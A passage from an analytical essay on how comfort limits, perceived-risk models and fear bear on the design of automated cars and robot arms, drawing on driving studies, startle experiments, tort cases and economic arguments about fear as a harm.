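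$$b = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 20} \approx 4.8 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

Ordinary brakes can manage this on a dry road. But if the designer has turned nuPlan's bound of 4.05 m/s² into a hard limit on the car, it reaches the pedestrian at a speed of

$$\sqrt{v^2 - 2bd} = \sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 4.05 \times 20} \approx 5.6 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 20 km/h. Enforcing the jerk bound as well makes the collision worse. The brakes then need almost a second to build up to 4.05 m/s², and the car hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

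The benchmarks don't reward a car for colliding rather than braking hard. NAVSIM's formula deducts two of twelve points for the hard stop and all twelve for the collision. The problem arises when a designer turns a bound meant for scoring into a constraint that the car may never break. A learned constraint could have the same effect if raters labelled every hard stop as unsafe and the system treated those labels as absolute.

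### A smooth ride with no room to stop

A comfortable ride can be dangerous well before anything goes wrong. A car travelling at a constant 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 15 metres behind another car at the same speed, has zero acceleration and jerk, so it passes nuPlan's comfort test. It also passes the time-to-collision test, because the gap isn't shrinking and the time to collision is therefore infinite.

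Now suppose that the car in front brakes and the follower brakes equally hard after a delay of $\tau$ seconds. Once their brakes are on, both cars need the same distance to stop. The follower loses only the ground that it covers during the delay, $v\tau$, so the cars collide if

$$v\tau > g, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \tau > \frac{g}{v} = \frac{15}{30} = 0.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

The longest safe delay for the follower is its time headway, whatever the braking force. Time to collision gives no warning here because it assumes that the car in front will keep its present speed.

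If the follower also has a hard comfort limit on braking, it will crash even if it reacts instantly. A leading car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 56 metres, while a follower limited to 4.05 m/s² needs 111 metres. To avoid a crash, the follower would have to start 55 metres behind, nearly four times the actual gap.

### The driver's risk field

Passengers may well notice the danger in the second example even though the comfort test does not detect it. Researchers have therefore tried to model perceived risk directly. Measures such as headway and time to collision are hard to compare between situations, or to combine when a driver faces two situations at once. In *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021) tested the driver's risk field, a single model meant to cover all such situations.

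The model divides the area around the car into a grid and gives each cell two numbers. One is a cost $C$ for being in that place, which is 0 on the car's own side of the road, 250 in the oncoming lane, 500 off the road and 5,000 where there is a parked car. The other is the strength of the field, $z$, which represents the driver's belief about how likely the car is to end up there. Perceived risk is the sum over all cells:

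$$R = \sum_{\text{cells}} z \times C.$$

To calculate $z$, the model first predicts the car's path by assuming that the steering wheel stays where it is. For a cell at distance $s$ along this path and distance $\ell$ to the side of it,

$$z = p\,(s - v\,t_{\text{la}})^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = (m + k|\delta|)\,s + c.$$

The first factor is largest at the car and falls to zero at the distance the car will cover in the look-ahead time $t_{\text{la}}$, which was 3 seconds in the test. The exponential makes the field fade towards the sides. The field's width $\sigma$ grows with distance, and does so faster when the steering angle $\delta$ is large, because people steer less precisely in sharp turns. The constants $p$, $m$, $k$ and $c$ set the field's height and width.

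In the close-following example, the look-ahead distance is 90 metres. With the fitted value of $p = 0.04$, the first factor is 225 at 15 metres and 36 at 60 metres, so the model assigns a high risk to tailgating even at equal speeds. But the formula omits the other car's speed, so a stationary car 15 metres ahead would get the same risk value as one moving at 30 metres per second, although only the stationary car would make a crash unavoidable.

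Kolekar and colleagues derived the costs from how people drove the track manually, so the costs don't measure injury either. They are closer to a record of what drivers steer away from, which makes them an early, simple kind of learned cost function.

The researchers tested the model with eight professional test drivers from Nissan, who rode 12 laps of a track in an automated car. The drivers had to be ready to take over, so Nissan's safety rules didn't allow them to hold a rating device, and they commented aloud instead. The researchers counted a stretch of track as risky if a driver mentioned risk or took control. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in perceived risk on curves, but only 59% beside a van parked just outside the lane. Professional test drivers probably find different things alarming than ordinary passengers do.

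The field is also narrow. With the fitted values and straight steering, a point 15 metres ahead and 3.5 metres (about one lane) to the side counts for less than a thousandth as much as a point straight ahead. This is a problem when a car in the next lane starts to cut in. In *AV-Occupant Perceived Risk Model for Cut-In Scenarios with Empirical Evaluation* (Barendswaard and Tong, 2024), 18 people watched reconstructions of two real cut-ins on a screen and moved a slider to show how risky each moment felt. In 76% of the responses, perceived risk rose as soon as the other car began to move across, which the original model did not predict. Barendswaard and Tong added an imaginary obstacle where the two paths would cross, which adds more risk as the other car approaches it. The revised model matched the early rise better in the more dangerous cut-in, but in busier traffic it overestimated the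 risk at the start of the milder one.

The more dangerous cut-in got higher risk ratings throughout, by 1.7 to 2.7 points out of 10. While the other car was changing lanes, ratings were 0.6 points higher if the scene included other road users and 1.1 points higher if it also included trees and buildings. The difference between those two scenes was not statistically significant. Some participants said that buildings made them feel safer because they associated buildings with lower speed limits.

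### How hard a collision would be to avoid

He, Happee and Wang (2024), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, start from a different theory, in which people feel at risk when driving becomes difficult. They measure difficulty by the smallest change in velocity that would take the car off a collision course, and call this potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD).

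The model first checks whether the cars are on a collision course. It uses the pilots' rule that two aircraft will collide if one stays at the same angle in the other pilot's view while getting closer. Because cars are wide, the model tracks the lines between the front corners of one car and the rear corners of the other. If some of these lines swing left and others swing right while the distance shrinks, the cars will hit each other.

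It then works out the safe set $V$, which contains every velocity that would avoid the collision. A velocity has a direction as well as a speed, so the car can reach the safe set by braking, steering or both. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the car's current velocity, the difficulty is the distance to the nearest safe one:

$$A = \min_{\mathbf{u} \in V} \lVert \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v} \rVert.$$

If the current velocity is already safe, $A$ is zero. This would make close following at equal speeds completely riskless, which is wrong both as physics and as psychology. The model therefore replaces each car's actual velocity with a perceived one,

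$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{a}\,t_a + \Delta\mathbf{v}.$$

The term $\mathbf{a}\,t_a$ is the change in the car's velocity over a short time $t_a$ at its current acceleration $\mathbf{a}$. The term $\Delta\mathbf{v}$ represents uncertainty, because the other car may suddenly brake or swerve and control of the passenger's own car is imprecise. It shifts both velocities in the direction that brings the cars together. The passenger then estimates that the follower in the example is on a collision course, so the difficulty is above zero.

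Finally, the model multiplies the difficulty by a weight for how bad the collision would be:

$$R = A \times \beta\left(\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}{v_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the other vehicle's share of the two vehicles' combined mass, $v_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference speed such as the speed limit, and $\alpha$ determines how strongly speed matters.

He and colleagues compared the models on two sets of ratings, one from a simulator in which cars merged and braked in front of an automated car, and one from an experiment in which obstacles suddenly appeared before a human driver. PCAD accounted for 90% of the variation in both sets. The driver's risk field accounted for 67% for the merging cars and 90% for the obstacles, the situation its developers had designed it for. These percentages are for average ratings of each type of event. For individual ratings, PCAD's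 typical error was about 2.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, so it predicts average ratings much better than those of a particular passenger.

The data also don't show how speed affects perceived risk. Speed barely varied in the merging experiment, and any $\alpha$ from 0 to 2.5 fitted reasonably well. This is a serious gap for a designer who wants to know whether perceived risk rises as fast as the danger, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed.

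### What a rating leaves out

*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that did not choose a formula in advance. Its 2,164 participants watched six-second clips of simulated motorway drives online and, after each clip, rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10. The 141,628 ratings covered 105 events, such as a car ahead braking hard or another car merging in front.

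One number per clip doesn't show how long the feeling of risk lasted, so the researchers reconstructed a curve for each event. They placed a pulse of risk at each scripted moment, such as the start of braking, and adjusted the pulses until the curve's peak in each clip matched the rating. The shape of the pulses came from a simulator experiment in which 25 people had rated risk continuously. The method worked well on nine held-out simulator events, with an average error of 0.29 points. There is some reason for caution about the timing. In their work on PCAD, He and colleagues had discarded continuous ratings from a merging experiment because participants pressed the sensor in a fixed pattern regardless of the current risk.

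A single rating for a clip doesn't show how long the perceived risk lasted. Perceived risk peaked at almost the same level in a clip where the car followed another closely throughout (5.4) and one where a car in front suddenly braked (5.1). But its average over the clip was 5.4 for the close following and 2.8 for the braking. A system that learned its limits from such ratings alone would treat a brief scare and constant tailgating as about equally bad. Viewers did sense the danger that nuPlan's comfort test and time to collision both miss in the second driving example.

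The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the curves from 36 measurements of the cars' motion. On events held out of training, its typical error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the driver's risk field. While perceived risk was rising, the network relied more on closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash. As perceived risk fell, it shifted toward gap size and the car's speed, which a formula with fixed weights can't do.

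The network matches the average feelings of people who watched a screen and felt no motion. He et al. did not compare those feelings with the actual risk of a crash. A car could therefore use the network to predict people's alarm on a motorway, but not to judge whether that alarm was justified.

Averaging drivers' risk ratings hides disagreement between them. Huang, Yang and Hu (2025), in *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, had 20 drivers rate video clips from nuPlan's data. They treated a rating as correct only at moments when enough drivers agreed, and had a model label the remaining moments in its training data. Their best model was right 88% of the time, but they tested it only on moments of agreement. If something alarmed a few drivers but the others overlooked it, this procedure would discard the alarmed drivers' ratings as noise.

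### The same motion with and without a pedestrian

Perceived risk also depends on information that motion sensors don't record. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people sat in a simulator that reproduced the motion of a real car. The car took a corner and stopped at a stop sign, either calmly or more dynamically, with harder braking. In half the runs, a pedestrian crossed in front of it. The accelerations were the same with and without the pedestrian, so a comfort test based on motion would rate both the same.

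Participants turned a knob to show how comfortable they felt. The pedestrian made no significant difference to comfort with the calm style, but roughly doubled the drop in comfort with the dynamic style. This reaction was sensible, because braking too late would have been far worse with someone in the road. Some participants said they trusted the car more after it stopped calmly for the pedestrian.

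Other reactions had less to do with danger. Before the last four runs, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One person found the next dynamic run more aggressive than before and was surprised to hear that it was identical. The researchers also discarded the ratings of a participant who thought it normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian. Most people would agree with excluding those ratings, but doing so required a judgment about whose sense of safety counts.

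The participants' facial expressions showed very little about how they felt. The researchers ran a facial-expression program on video of 24 people during the dynamic run with the pedestrian, the run that felt worst. Fifteen people stayed neutral throughout. Of the nine who reacted, eight looked happy, usually after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression. The smiles may have been relief, in which case a system that treated them as approval would learn to rate a frightening stop as a good one.

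The method had weaknesses. The program often misclassifies fear as sadness or surprise, some participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and everyone knew they were in a simulator. But when the researchers watched the recordings themselves, they found no visible reactions that the program had missed. Skin conductance did distinguish the calm driving style from the dynamic one, although the car's motion alone predicted the comfort ratings better than skin conductance alone.

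### Earlier braking and larger gaps

Comfort and safety do not conflict as long as the car has enough time and space. At 50 km/h, a car that starts braking 39 metres before a crossing can stop at 2.5 m/s², one of the rates passengers on the test track preferred. If it has already slowed to 40 km/h, it can stop within 20 metres at 3.1 m/s², which is within nuPlan's bound. On the motorway, a gap of 60 metres instead of 15 increases the follower's longest safe reaction delay from half a second to two seconds. The larger gap also allows gentler braking. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower reacts at once, the follower can stop in time at 3.9 m/s².

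Passengers seem to like gentle, cautious driving. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road*, interviewed 27 people aged 61 to 88 after a 20-minute ride through Delft in what they believed was an automated van. A hidden human was driving, with instructions to brake gently and keep large distances from other road users. From the interviews, the researchers concluded that automated vehicles should drive smoothly and cautiously, and react early to unexpected events. Participants had tried only one style, though, so the study can't show that they would have disliked a brisker one. In an earlier experiment that the paper mentions, drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred automated driving that was faster than their own. Peng and colleagues also found that people could be psychologically at ease while physically uncomfortable.

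A car can brake earlier only if it detects the hazard early, and larger gaps slow the trip somewhat. When a pedestrian appears without warning, a hard stop may be the only way to avoid a collision. Carlowitz and colleagues varied how long a pedestrian was visible before the car reached a crossing, and people accepted braking at 3.5 m/s² more readily when the pedestrian appeared unexpectedly. At a blind intersection, the braking rate affected comfort more than whether another vehicle was approaching. A passenger who is reading, or whose view is blocked, may feel only the jolt and call a stop unsafe even if it prevented a collision.

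## Whether fear of a harmless machine is itself a harm

A passenger who calls a car's life-saving stop unsafe is wrong about the danger but was still frightened. One can argue that the fright should count against the car because frightened people move suddenly and get hurt, or because fear is bad for people even if nothing follows from it. These arguments support different limits on the car's behavior. If only the sudden movement matters, there is nothing wrong with frightening a passenger who is strapped in and can't reach the controls.

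### Fear that makes people move

The argument from movement has four steps:

1. Some machine movements startle people although the movement itself could not injure them.
2. Startled people move suddenly and without control.
3. A sudden movement can cause an injury, for instance by putting a hand in the arm's path or on a blade beside it.
4. Designers should prevent injuries that they can foresee, including those that come about through a person's reflexes.

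If all four hold, always stopping in time and moving too slowly to injure are not enough to make the arm at the bench harmless. Whether it is harmless also depends on what the worker's hand might hit during a flinch.

An English court accepted something like the last step in Jones v Boyce (1816). A rein broke on a moving coach, and a passenger jumped off and broke his leg. The coach never overturned, so he would probably have been fine in his seat. The coach's owner still had to pay, because the jury thought jumping was a reasonable response to the apparent danger.

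In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) measured how often a robot arm startles people and turned the results into a speed limit. Their unit is a working version of the startle component in the design by Hamad and colleagues. Some earlier planners protected people from their own reflexes by assuming that a person might move as far and as fast as humanly possible at any moment, which keeps the robot far away. Kirschner and colleagues hoped that a robot that rarely startles anyone could safely work closer to people.

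In their experiment, 29 people did a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved about on the other side of the table. Now and then the arm came straight towards them and stopped at one of six distances from the tablet's edge, from 25 centimetres down to zero. At zero, it was about 4 centimetres from their fingertips. The arm moved at a constant 0.25 metres per second in one set of approaches and at 0.55 to 1 metre per second in the other, where the fastest approaches ended nearest the person.

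Two coders watched the videos and marked every approach that produced a sign of startle or surprise, such as jerking shoulders, a frozen posture, rapid blinking or raised eyebrows. They also counted a delayed smile, on the theory that people smile with relief after a fright. The coders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.805 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The share of approaches that startled people, for each speed and distance, gives a map of startle risk. The designer chooses the highest acceptable share, in this case 15%, and draws a line through the map to separate permitted speeds from forbidden ones. If $x$ is the distance from the edge of the person's workspace in metres, the speeds that Kirschner and colleagues later tested lie on the line

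$$v_{\text{startle}} = 0.03 + 1.5\,x \quad \text{metres per second.}$$

The arm then follows the rule

$$v = \begin{cases} \min\{v_{\text{desired}},\; v_{\text{injury}},\; v_{\text{startle}}\} & \text{if } x \le 0.30,\\ \min\{v_{\text{desired}},\; v_{\text{injury}}\} & \text{if } x > 0.30. \end{cases}$$

Here $v_{\text{desired}}$ is the speed the task calls for. An existing controller, the Safe Motion Unit, supplies $v_{\text{injury}}$ from data on collision injuries. This limit depends on the arm's effective mass in its direction of travel, the shape of the tool and the body part it might hit. Because the arm takes the lowest of the three speeds, the startle limit can slow it but cannot let it exceed the injury limit. A single budget for fright and danger together would not guarantee this.

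The startle limit has a price. Suppose that the injury limit is the 0.26 metres per second that Svarny and colleagues calculated for a UR10e, which is a different arm. The startle limit drops below this speed at about 15 centimetres. At 0.26 metres per second, the last 30 centimetres would take 1.15 seconds. Under both limits they take

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.153}{0.26} + \int_0^{0.153} \frac{dx}{0.03 + 1.5\,x} \approx 0.56 + 1.44 = 2.0 \text{ seconds.}$$

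An arm that makes a thousand such approaches in a shift would lose about 14 minutes.

Kirschner and colleagues tested the rule on 11 people, with these results:

| Distance from the workspace edge | Speed | Startled, according to coder 1 | Startled, according to coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
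| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

They report that the rule succeeded at five of the six distances, but this is true only on the second coder's count; on the first coder's, it succeeded at four. The coders disagreed about a single reaction at 5 centimetres, which implies that each percentage comes from only about 20 approaches. Even the second coder's 14% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 36%. The study also had no comparison group working with an unrestricted arm.

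The failure at the closest distance matters most for the worker at the bench, where the robot arm also stops four centimetres from the worker's hand. At that distance, the arm in the test was moving at only 3 centimetres per second and still startled people in a quarter to a half of the approaches, so slowing it further would hardly help. If a job requires the arm to come that close, the designer has to reduce the startle another way or make sure a flinch can't hurt anyone.

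People also reacted much more often to the first approach, which they weren't expecting, so Kirschner and colleagues left it out of the map. Leaving it out makes sense for workers who know the arm, but the 15% limit is probably too lenient for a visitor meeting it for the first time. Kirschner and colleagues warn that their results don't generalise to other robots, tasks or people, and suggest a lower limit for someone who is sleepy and a higher one for someone watching the arm closely.

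There is much less evidence that being startled leads to injury. The 15% includes raised eyebrows and relieved smiles, which do not put a hand in danger. None of the reactions was a collision, and the experiment did not measure how far or in which direction people's hands moved.

Haney, Ammons and Choi, in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (2025), also warn that sudden movements near a robot may lead to collisions or make them more forceful. They had 56 people sort objects opposite a virtual robot arm. As the arm's joints sped up from 60 to 180 degrees per second, average fear rose from 1.18 to 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 6, and people found the work more demanding. But they took no longer over the task and spent no more time waiting between reaches. The experiment gives little support to the argument that fear causes dangerous movements, but it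 doesn't refute it either, because someone could flinch for a moment and still finish in the same time, and a virtual arm can't hit anyone.

Fear can also make people more careful. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz point out that people handle a kitchen knife differently if they think it is very sharp, and drive differently on roads that seem difficult. A worker who is slightly afraid of a robot arm may keep both hands well away from it. Removing the fear would then prevent some startled movements but also reduce useful caution, so injuries could rise or fall.

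An invented calculation shows what the 15% leaves out. Suppose that the arm startles the worker in 15% of approaches, and that one startled movement in a thousand ends with a cut from a blade on the bench. Over a thousand approaches per shift, the expected number of cuts is

$$1000 \times 0.15 \times 0.001 = 0.15,$$

or about one cut a week. Nobody would accept that. If the bench has no blade and nothing else that could injure a flinching hand, the same 15% causes no injuries at all, and the startle limit slows the arm for no gain in physical safety. A designer who relies on the argument from movement should therefore set the limit according to what is within the worker's reach, and remove the blade first if possible.

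The argument that fear can cause dangerous reactions also applies to vehicles and software, though less often. A frightened passenger might grab the wheel. A user who sees a software agent wiping what looks like the company's database might cut the power halfway through a legitimate operation and damage real files. In both cases the designer could also keep the reaction from causing harm, for instance by making the software operation safe to interrupt.

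### Fear as a harm in its own right

The other argument doesn't need anyone to move:

1. Fear and stress are bad for the person who feels them, even if no injury follows.
2. A machine that frightens someone has therefore harmed them.
3. Designers should limit the harm that their machines do.
4. So frightening behaviour should count against the machine's limits, even if nobody was in danger.

Fear is unpleasant, and lasting stress can also damage health. It is less clear that a machine is responsible for every fear people have of it. Even if fear is a harm, a designer could weigh it against the benefits of a faster arm instead of setting a limit on it.

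European law already requires manufacturers to reduce some of this stress. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Point 1.1.6 of its Annex III, on ergonomics, requires that the operator's discomfort, fatigue and "physical and psychological stress" be "eliminated or reduced to the minimum possible" under the intended conditions of use. Where relevant, machines with some autonomy must also tell operators in an understandable way what they are going to do and why. Point 1.3.7, on moving parts, requires manufacturers to adapt the prevention of both dangerous contact and psychological stress to the way people and machines share a space.

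This requirement is weaker than a ban on frightening people. The same annex defines a hazard much as ISO 12100 does, as a potential source of "injury or damage to health". Under its general principles, a requirement applies only when the corresponding hazard exists. A manufacturer could argue that a brief fright which damages nobody's health is not a hazard, so there is no duty to reduce it. A worker could answer that the annex names psychological stress separately, alongside dangerous contact, which would be pointless if only damage to health counted. Either way, the annex gives no number for "the minimum possible". The regulation also excludes ordinary motor vehicles, and a software agent that runs on an office computer isn't machinery.

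ISO 13482 covers service robots, which the main industrial standard leaves out. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of its second edition, has a clause on "mental stress" next to one on physical stress and posture, and a later section on people's awareness of robots. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, but in June 2026 it was still in the approval phase and the 2014 edition remained in force.

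Tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs done to them, goes further in that it has long treated some frights as wrongs even if nobody gets hurt. In an English case from 1348, a man who wanted wine after closing time beat on a tavern door with a hatchet. When the tavern keeper's wife put her head out of the window and told him to stop, he struck at her with the hatchet and missed, but still had to pay damages. Lawyers call this assault, as distinct from battery, which requires contact. Under the usual modern definition, a person commits assault by intentionally making someone else apprehend an imminent harmful or offensive contact.

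In the law of assault, "apprehend" means expect. A boxer who sees a stranger's punch coming can sue for assault even if he isn't afraid. Someone struck while asleep can't, because they expected nothing, although they can sue for battery. An act can be assault even if it was harmless in fact, such as pointing an unloaded gun at someone who has reason to think it is loaded.

Many courts also require the apprehension to be reasonable, judged by what the victim could know at the time. This test applies fairly well to people working beside a machine. A new worker who sees a heavy mechanical arm swing towards their hand has good reason to expect a blow, because they haven't seen the engineers' tests of the stopping function. After the arm has stopped in time on a thousand occasions, expecting a blow is much less reasonable, even if the worker still flinches.

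But assault also requires intent, and the designer of a robot arm is not trying to make anyone expect a blow. Courts award damages much less readily when the fright results from carelessness. In Consolidated Rail Corporation v Gottshall (1994), the United States Supreme Court adopted a "zone of danger" test, which allows railway workers to recover damages for negligently caused emotional injury only if they suffered a physical impact or were at immediate risk of physical harm. The worker at the bench would fail this test because the arm put nobody at risk. The law of assault therefore shows that a fright can be a wrong without any injury, but it gives little support to the idea that every fright from a machine is a wrong.

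The philosopher Robert Nozick used fear for a different purpose in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked why a society should forbid people from violating each other's rights rather than let them do so if they fully compensate the victim. This resembles the choice between a constraint and a penalty, since a penalty lets an agent do anything whose reward outweighs it.

Part of Nozick's answer is fear. If anyone were allowed to break your arm as long as they paid you enough to make up for it, you would still live in fear of it. An attacker who breaks someone's arm can compensate that person for the injury and the fear, but everyone else who was afraid gets nothing, because no single attacker caused their fear. Nozick concluded that a society may prohibit acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated. The same reasoning applies to acts that only risk an injury,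 since paying the few people who get hurt leaves out the many who were afraid.

This is a good argument for making injury a constraint. A factory shouldn't be free to run an arm that breaks bones just because it can afford the settlements. But the argument gives little support for prohibiting harmless behaviour, because the people in Nozick's example are right about what might happen to them and would still be afraid if they knew all the facts. If fear alone could justify a prohibition, anyone's freedom to act would depend on how nervous their neighbours were. Nozick also held that those who forbid a risky act for their own security must compensate the people the ban disadvantages. At the bench, a nervous visitor who wants the arm to stay back might therefore owe compensation to the workers who lose their bonus.

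### Harmless water that frightens a town

In *Trouble in Happyville*, the economist Paul Portney (1992) describes a case of fear without danger. He asks readers to imagine being the director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. All of them believe that a natural substance in the drinking water may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate, and each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year for a system to remove it. The ten best risk assessors in the world, some of whom work for an activist group that campaigns against environmental cancer, have found no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this to the residents repeatedly and skilfully, but they distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

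Portney asked what removing the substance is worth each year. Economists generally measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, which here is $1 million. The benefit is zero if it is measured by the effect on cancer. He then changed the story so that a company had polluted the water and someone had sued it. Would a reader who had answered $1 million also make the company pay $1 million a year in damages?

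Portney left both questions open, but comparing them shows that it matters who pays. If the residents want to spend their own money on peace of mind, the director has little reason to stop them. Making someone else pay for a danger that doesn't exist is much harder to justify. A limit on a robot is usually more like the lawsuit, because the frightened person gets the relief while employers, customers or other workers bear the burden of a slower machine.

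The $1 million is also a bad measure of the fear. The residents are offering $1,000 to avoid cancer, not to feel calmer, and they would offer nothing if they learned the truth. Real surveys have a related problem. *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks* reports that people were willing to pay extremely large amounts to reduce risks from plastic bottles, a herbicide and traces of medicines in water, even if they weren't sure that the risk applied to them.

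Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposes a way to count the fear without pretending that the danger is real. Regulators already put a price on minor complaints such as headaches and coughs. They predict how many headache-days a rule would prevent and multiply the number by a standard price per day, which they get from surveys. Adler would do the same for fear. A rule's benefit then includes

$$B = p \times (F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{after}}),$$

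where $F$ is the total number of fear-days in the population and $p$ is the price of one fear-day. If each resident of Happyville spends 50 days a year in fear of the water and a fear-day costs $10, then ending the fear is worth $500,000 a year, whether or not the water is dangerous. These two figures are invented. A real price would have to come from surveys, which may well exaggerate it.

Fear-days can also help decide whether to move the arm back from the bench. Suppose 30 workers are afraid of the arm, a fear-day costs $20, and moving the arm back would cost the factory $50,000 a year in lost output. If the workers get used to the arm after ten shifts, the total is 300 fear-days, or $6,000, and the arm should probably stay where it is. If they are still afraid on all 220 shifts of the year, the total is 6,600 fear-days, or $132,000, and the arm should move back. The decision therefore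 depends on how quickly people get used to a robot, which single-session experiments can't measure.

Adler's method is consistent with the claim that fear is bad in itself, but not with the claim that it always violates a constraint, because the method puts a price on each fear-day that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Some people will find this too permissive, since it would let a factory terrify one worker if the robot arm saved enough money. A designer can answer this objection by capping how much fear any one person has to endure and weighing milder fear against the benefits.

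Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, give another reason to clean the water. They compare two well-meaning directors, a populist who tries to make people as well off as possible according to the people's own beliefs, and a paternalist who does so according to the director's beliefs. Unsurprisingly, the populist may clean the water. They show that the paternalist, who knows that the water is fine, may do so as well, because people respond to what the director does.

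Suppose that frightened residents each spend $300 a year on bottled water, and that they would stop if the town installed a treatment system costing $200 per resident. The system prevents no cancer, but each resident ends up $100 better off. The paternalist can support it without deciding whether fear is itself a harm, because the system costs less than the money residents would otherwise waste.

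This resembles the argument from movement, in which fear also matters because of what it leads people to do. Workers who fear an arm might work around it, switch it off or leave for another job, and any of these could be worse than moving the arm back a little. A related paper, *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, adds that in many situations the best change in policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, and not on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. A designer who adjusts an arm for workers who fear it too much may therefore have equal reason to adjust it for workers who fear it too little.

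### Mistaken, curable and prejudiced fears

Mistaken fear hurts as much as accurate fear. If two residents of Happyville lie awake in fear for the same number of nights, one because of the town's cancer rate and the other because of a dream, Adler's method counts their nights equally. A court applying the test of reasonable apprehension would treat them differently, because only the cancer rate is evidence.

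Both approaches seem right, but for different questions. The reason for the fear is irrelevant to how much people are suffering, but it matters a lot in deciding who should bear the cost of ending it. A company that gives people good grounds for fear should pay to remove them, even if the grounds turn out to be misleading. It has no such duty to someone whose fear comes only from a dream about its robot. This is also why a designer can't simply dismiss fears that the engineers believe are mistaken. The person who is afraid usually doesn't have the engineers' evidence, and sometimes the engineers have missed something.

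Information can easily prevent some of these fears. The user who watches an agent wipe a database is afraid because they don't know the database is a disposable copy. A one-line message on the screen beforehand would prevent the fear without restricting the agent, so it makes more sense here to require the message than to forbid the wiping.

Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must first design out a hazard or minimise its risk, then add protection against what remains, and only then inform users about the rest. Information comes last because a warning leaves the hazard in place. But when fear comes from a mistaken belief, a convincing explanation removes its cause.

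Information doesn't always relieve fear. In Happyville it failed because people didn't trust the officials, and if those officials had lied to them before, the distrust was reasonable. It can also fail because a startle is a reflex, not a belief. The participants in Kirschner and colleagues' experiments knew that the arm was moving, and after its first approach they knew that it would come towards them, but some were startled anyway. If an explanation has failed and the fear is strong, the designer must either restrict the machine or let people stay afraid.

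Prejudiced fear is a problem for anyone who thinks all fear should count. Suppose a man who can't use his arms eats in a café with the help of a robot arm on his wheelchair. The arm is slow and light and has never hurt anyone, but some customers find it, and him, disturbing. If the arm learned its limits from these customers, it might learn not to move while they are nearby, and then he couldn't eat.

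The United States Supreme Court decided a similar case about fear of people in City of Cleburne v Cleburne Living Center (1985). A Texas city had refused a permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, partly because neighbours were afraid of the residents. The court held that negative attitudes and unsubstantiated fear were not acceptable grounds for the refusal, even though the neighbours' fear was real and presumably unpleasant.

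The same principle protects the man in the café. A fear can be a real harm without being a reason to limit what someone else may do. But a fear of robots as such isn't necessarily unfair to anyone. If customers dislike a robot waiter's lifelike face, the café can change the face without wronging the robot, assuming that robots have no interests of their own. The designer has to ask whether a person loses something when the machine is changed to accommodate a fear. That loss is harder to notice when the fear is about a voice with a foreign accent, or about a delivery robot that only the poorer side of town relies on.

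### When giving way to fear costs lives

*Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) argues that fear of automated cars is already doing harm. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark intersections and waited for confirmation from remote staff, who couldn't keep up with the requests. Videos of the stranded cars spread, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night without a crash. Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers.

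By Waymo's own figures, over more than 220 million miles its cars were involved in 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads. Slotkin adds that analyses in peer-reviewed journals have reached similar conclusions. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have about 6 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. If fear kept half of that travel in human-driven cars, the total would be 50 plus 3, or 53. If a regulator banned Waymo's cars to spare people that fear, the total would be 100.

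Given these numbers, public fear shouldn't be a veto on automated cars, but that doesn't mean designers should ignore it. Slotkin regards making a safe machine feel safe as a separate job that the industry has neglected. If fear keeps people in more dangerous cars, reducing it saves lives. It could even be worth giving up a little physical safety to do so. If a more reassuring style of driving raised the number of crashes from 6 to 7 but persuaded everyone to switch, the total would fall from 53 to 7.

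This is the paternalistic director's reasoning with injuries in place of money, and it is riskier here because the design is certain to include the extra crash, while the change in people's choices is only a forecast. The person hit may well be a pedestrian, who gained nothing from the passengers' peace of mind. Earlier braking and larger gaps avoid this problem because they can make a ride both calmer and safer, so a designer should try them before trading one kind of safety for the other.

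## Near misses and alarm as evidence of danger

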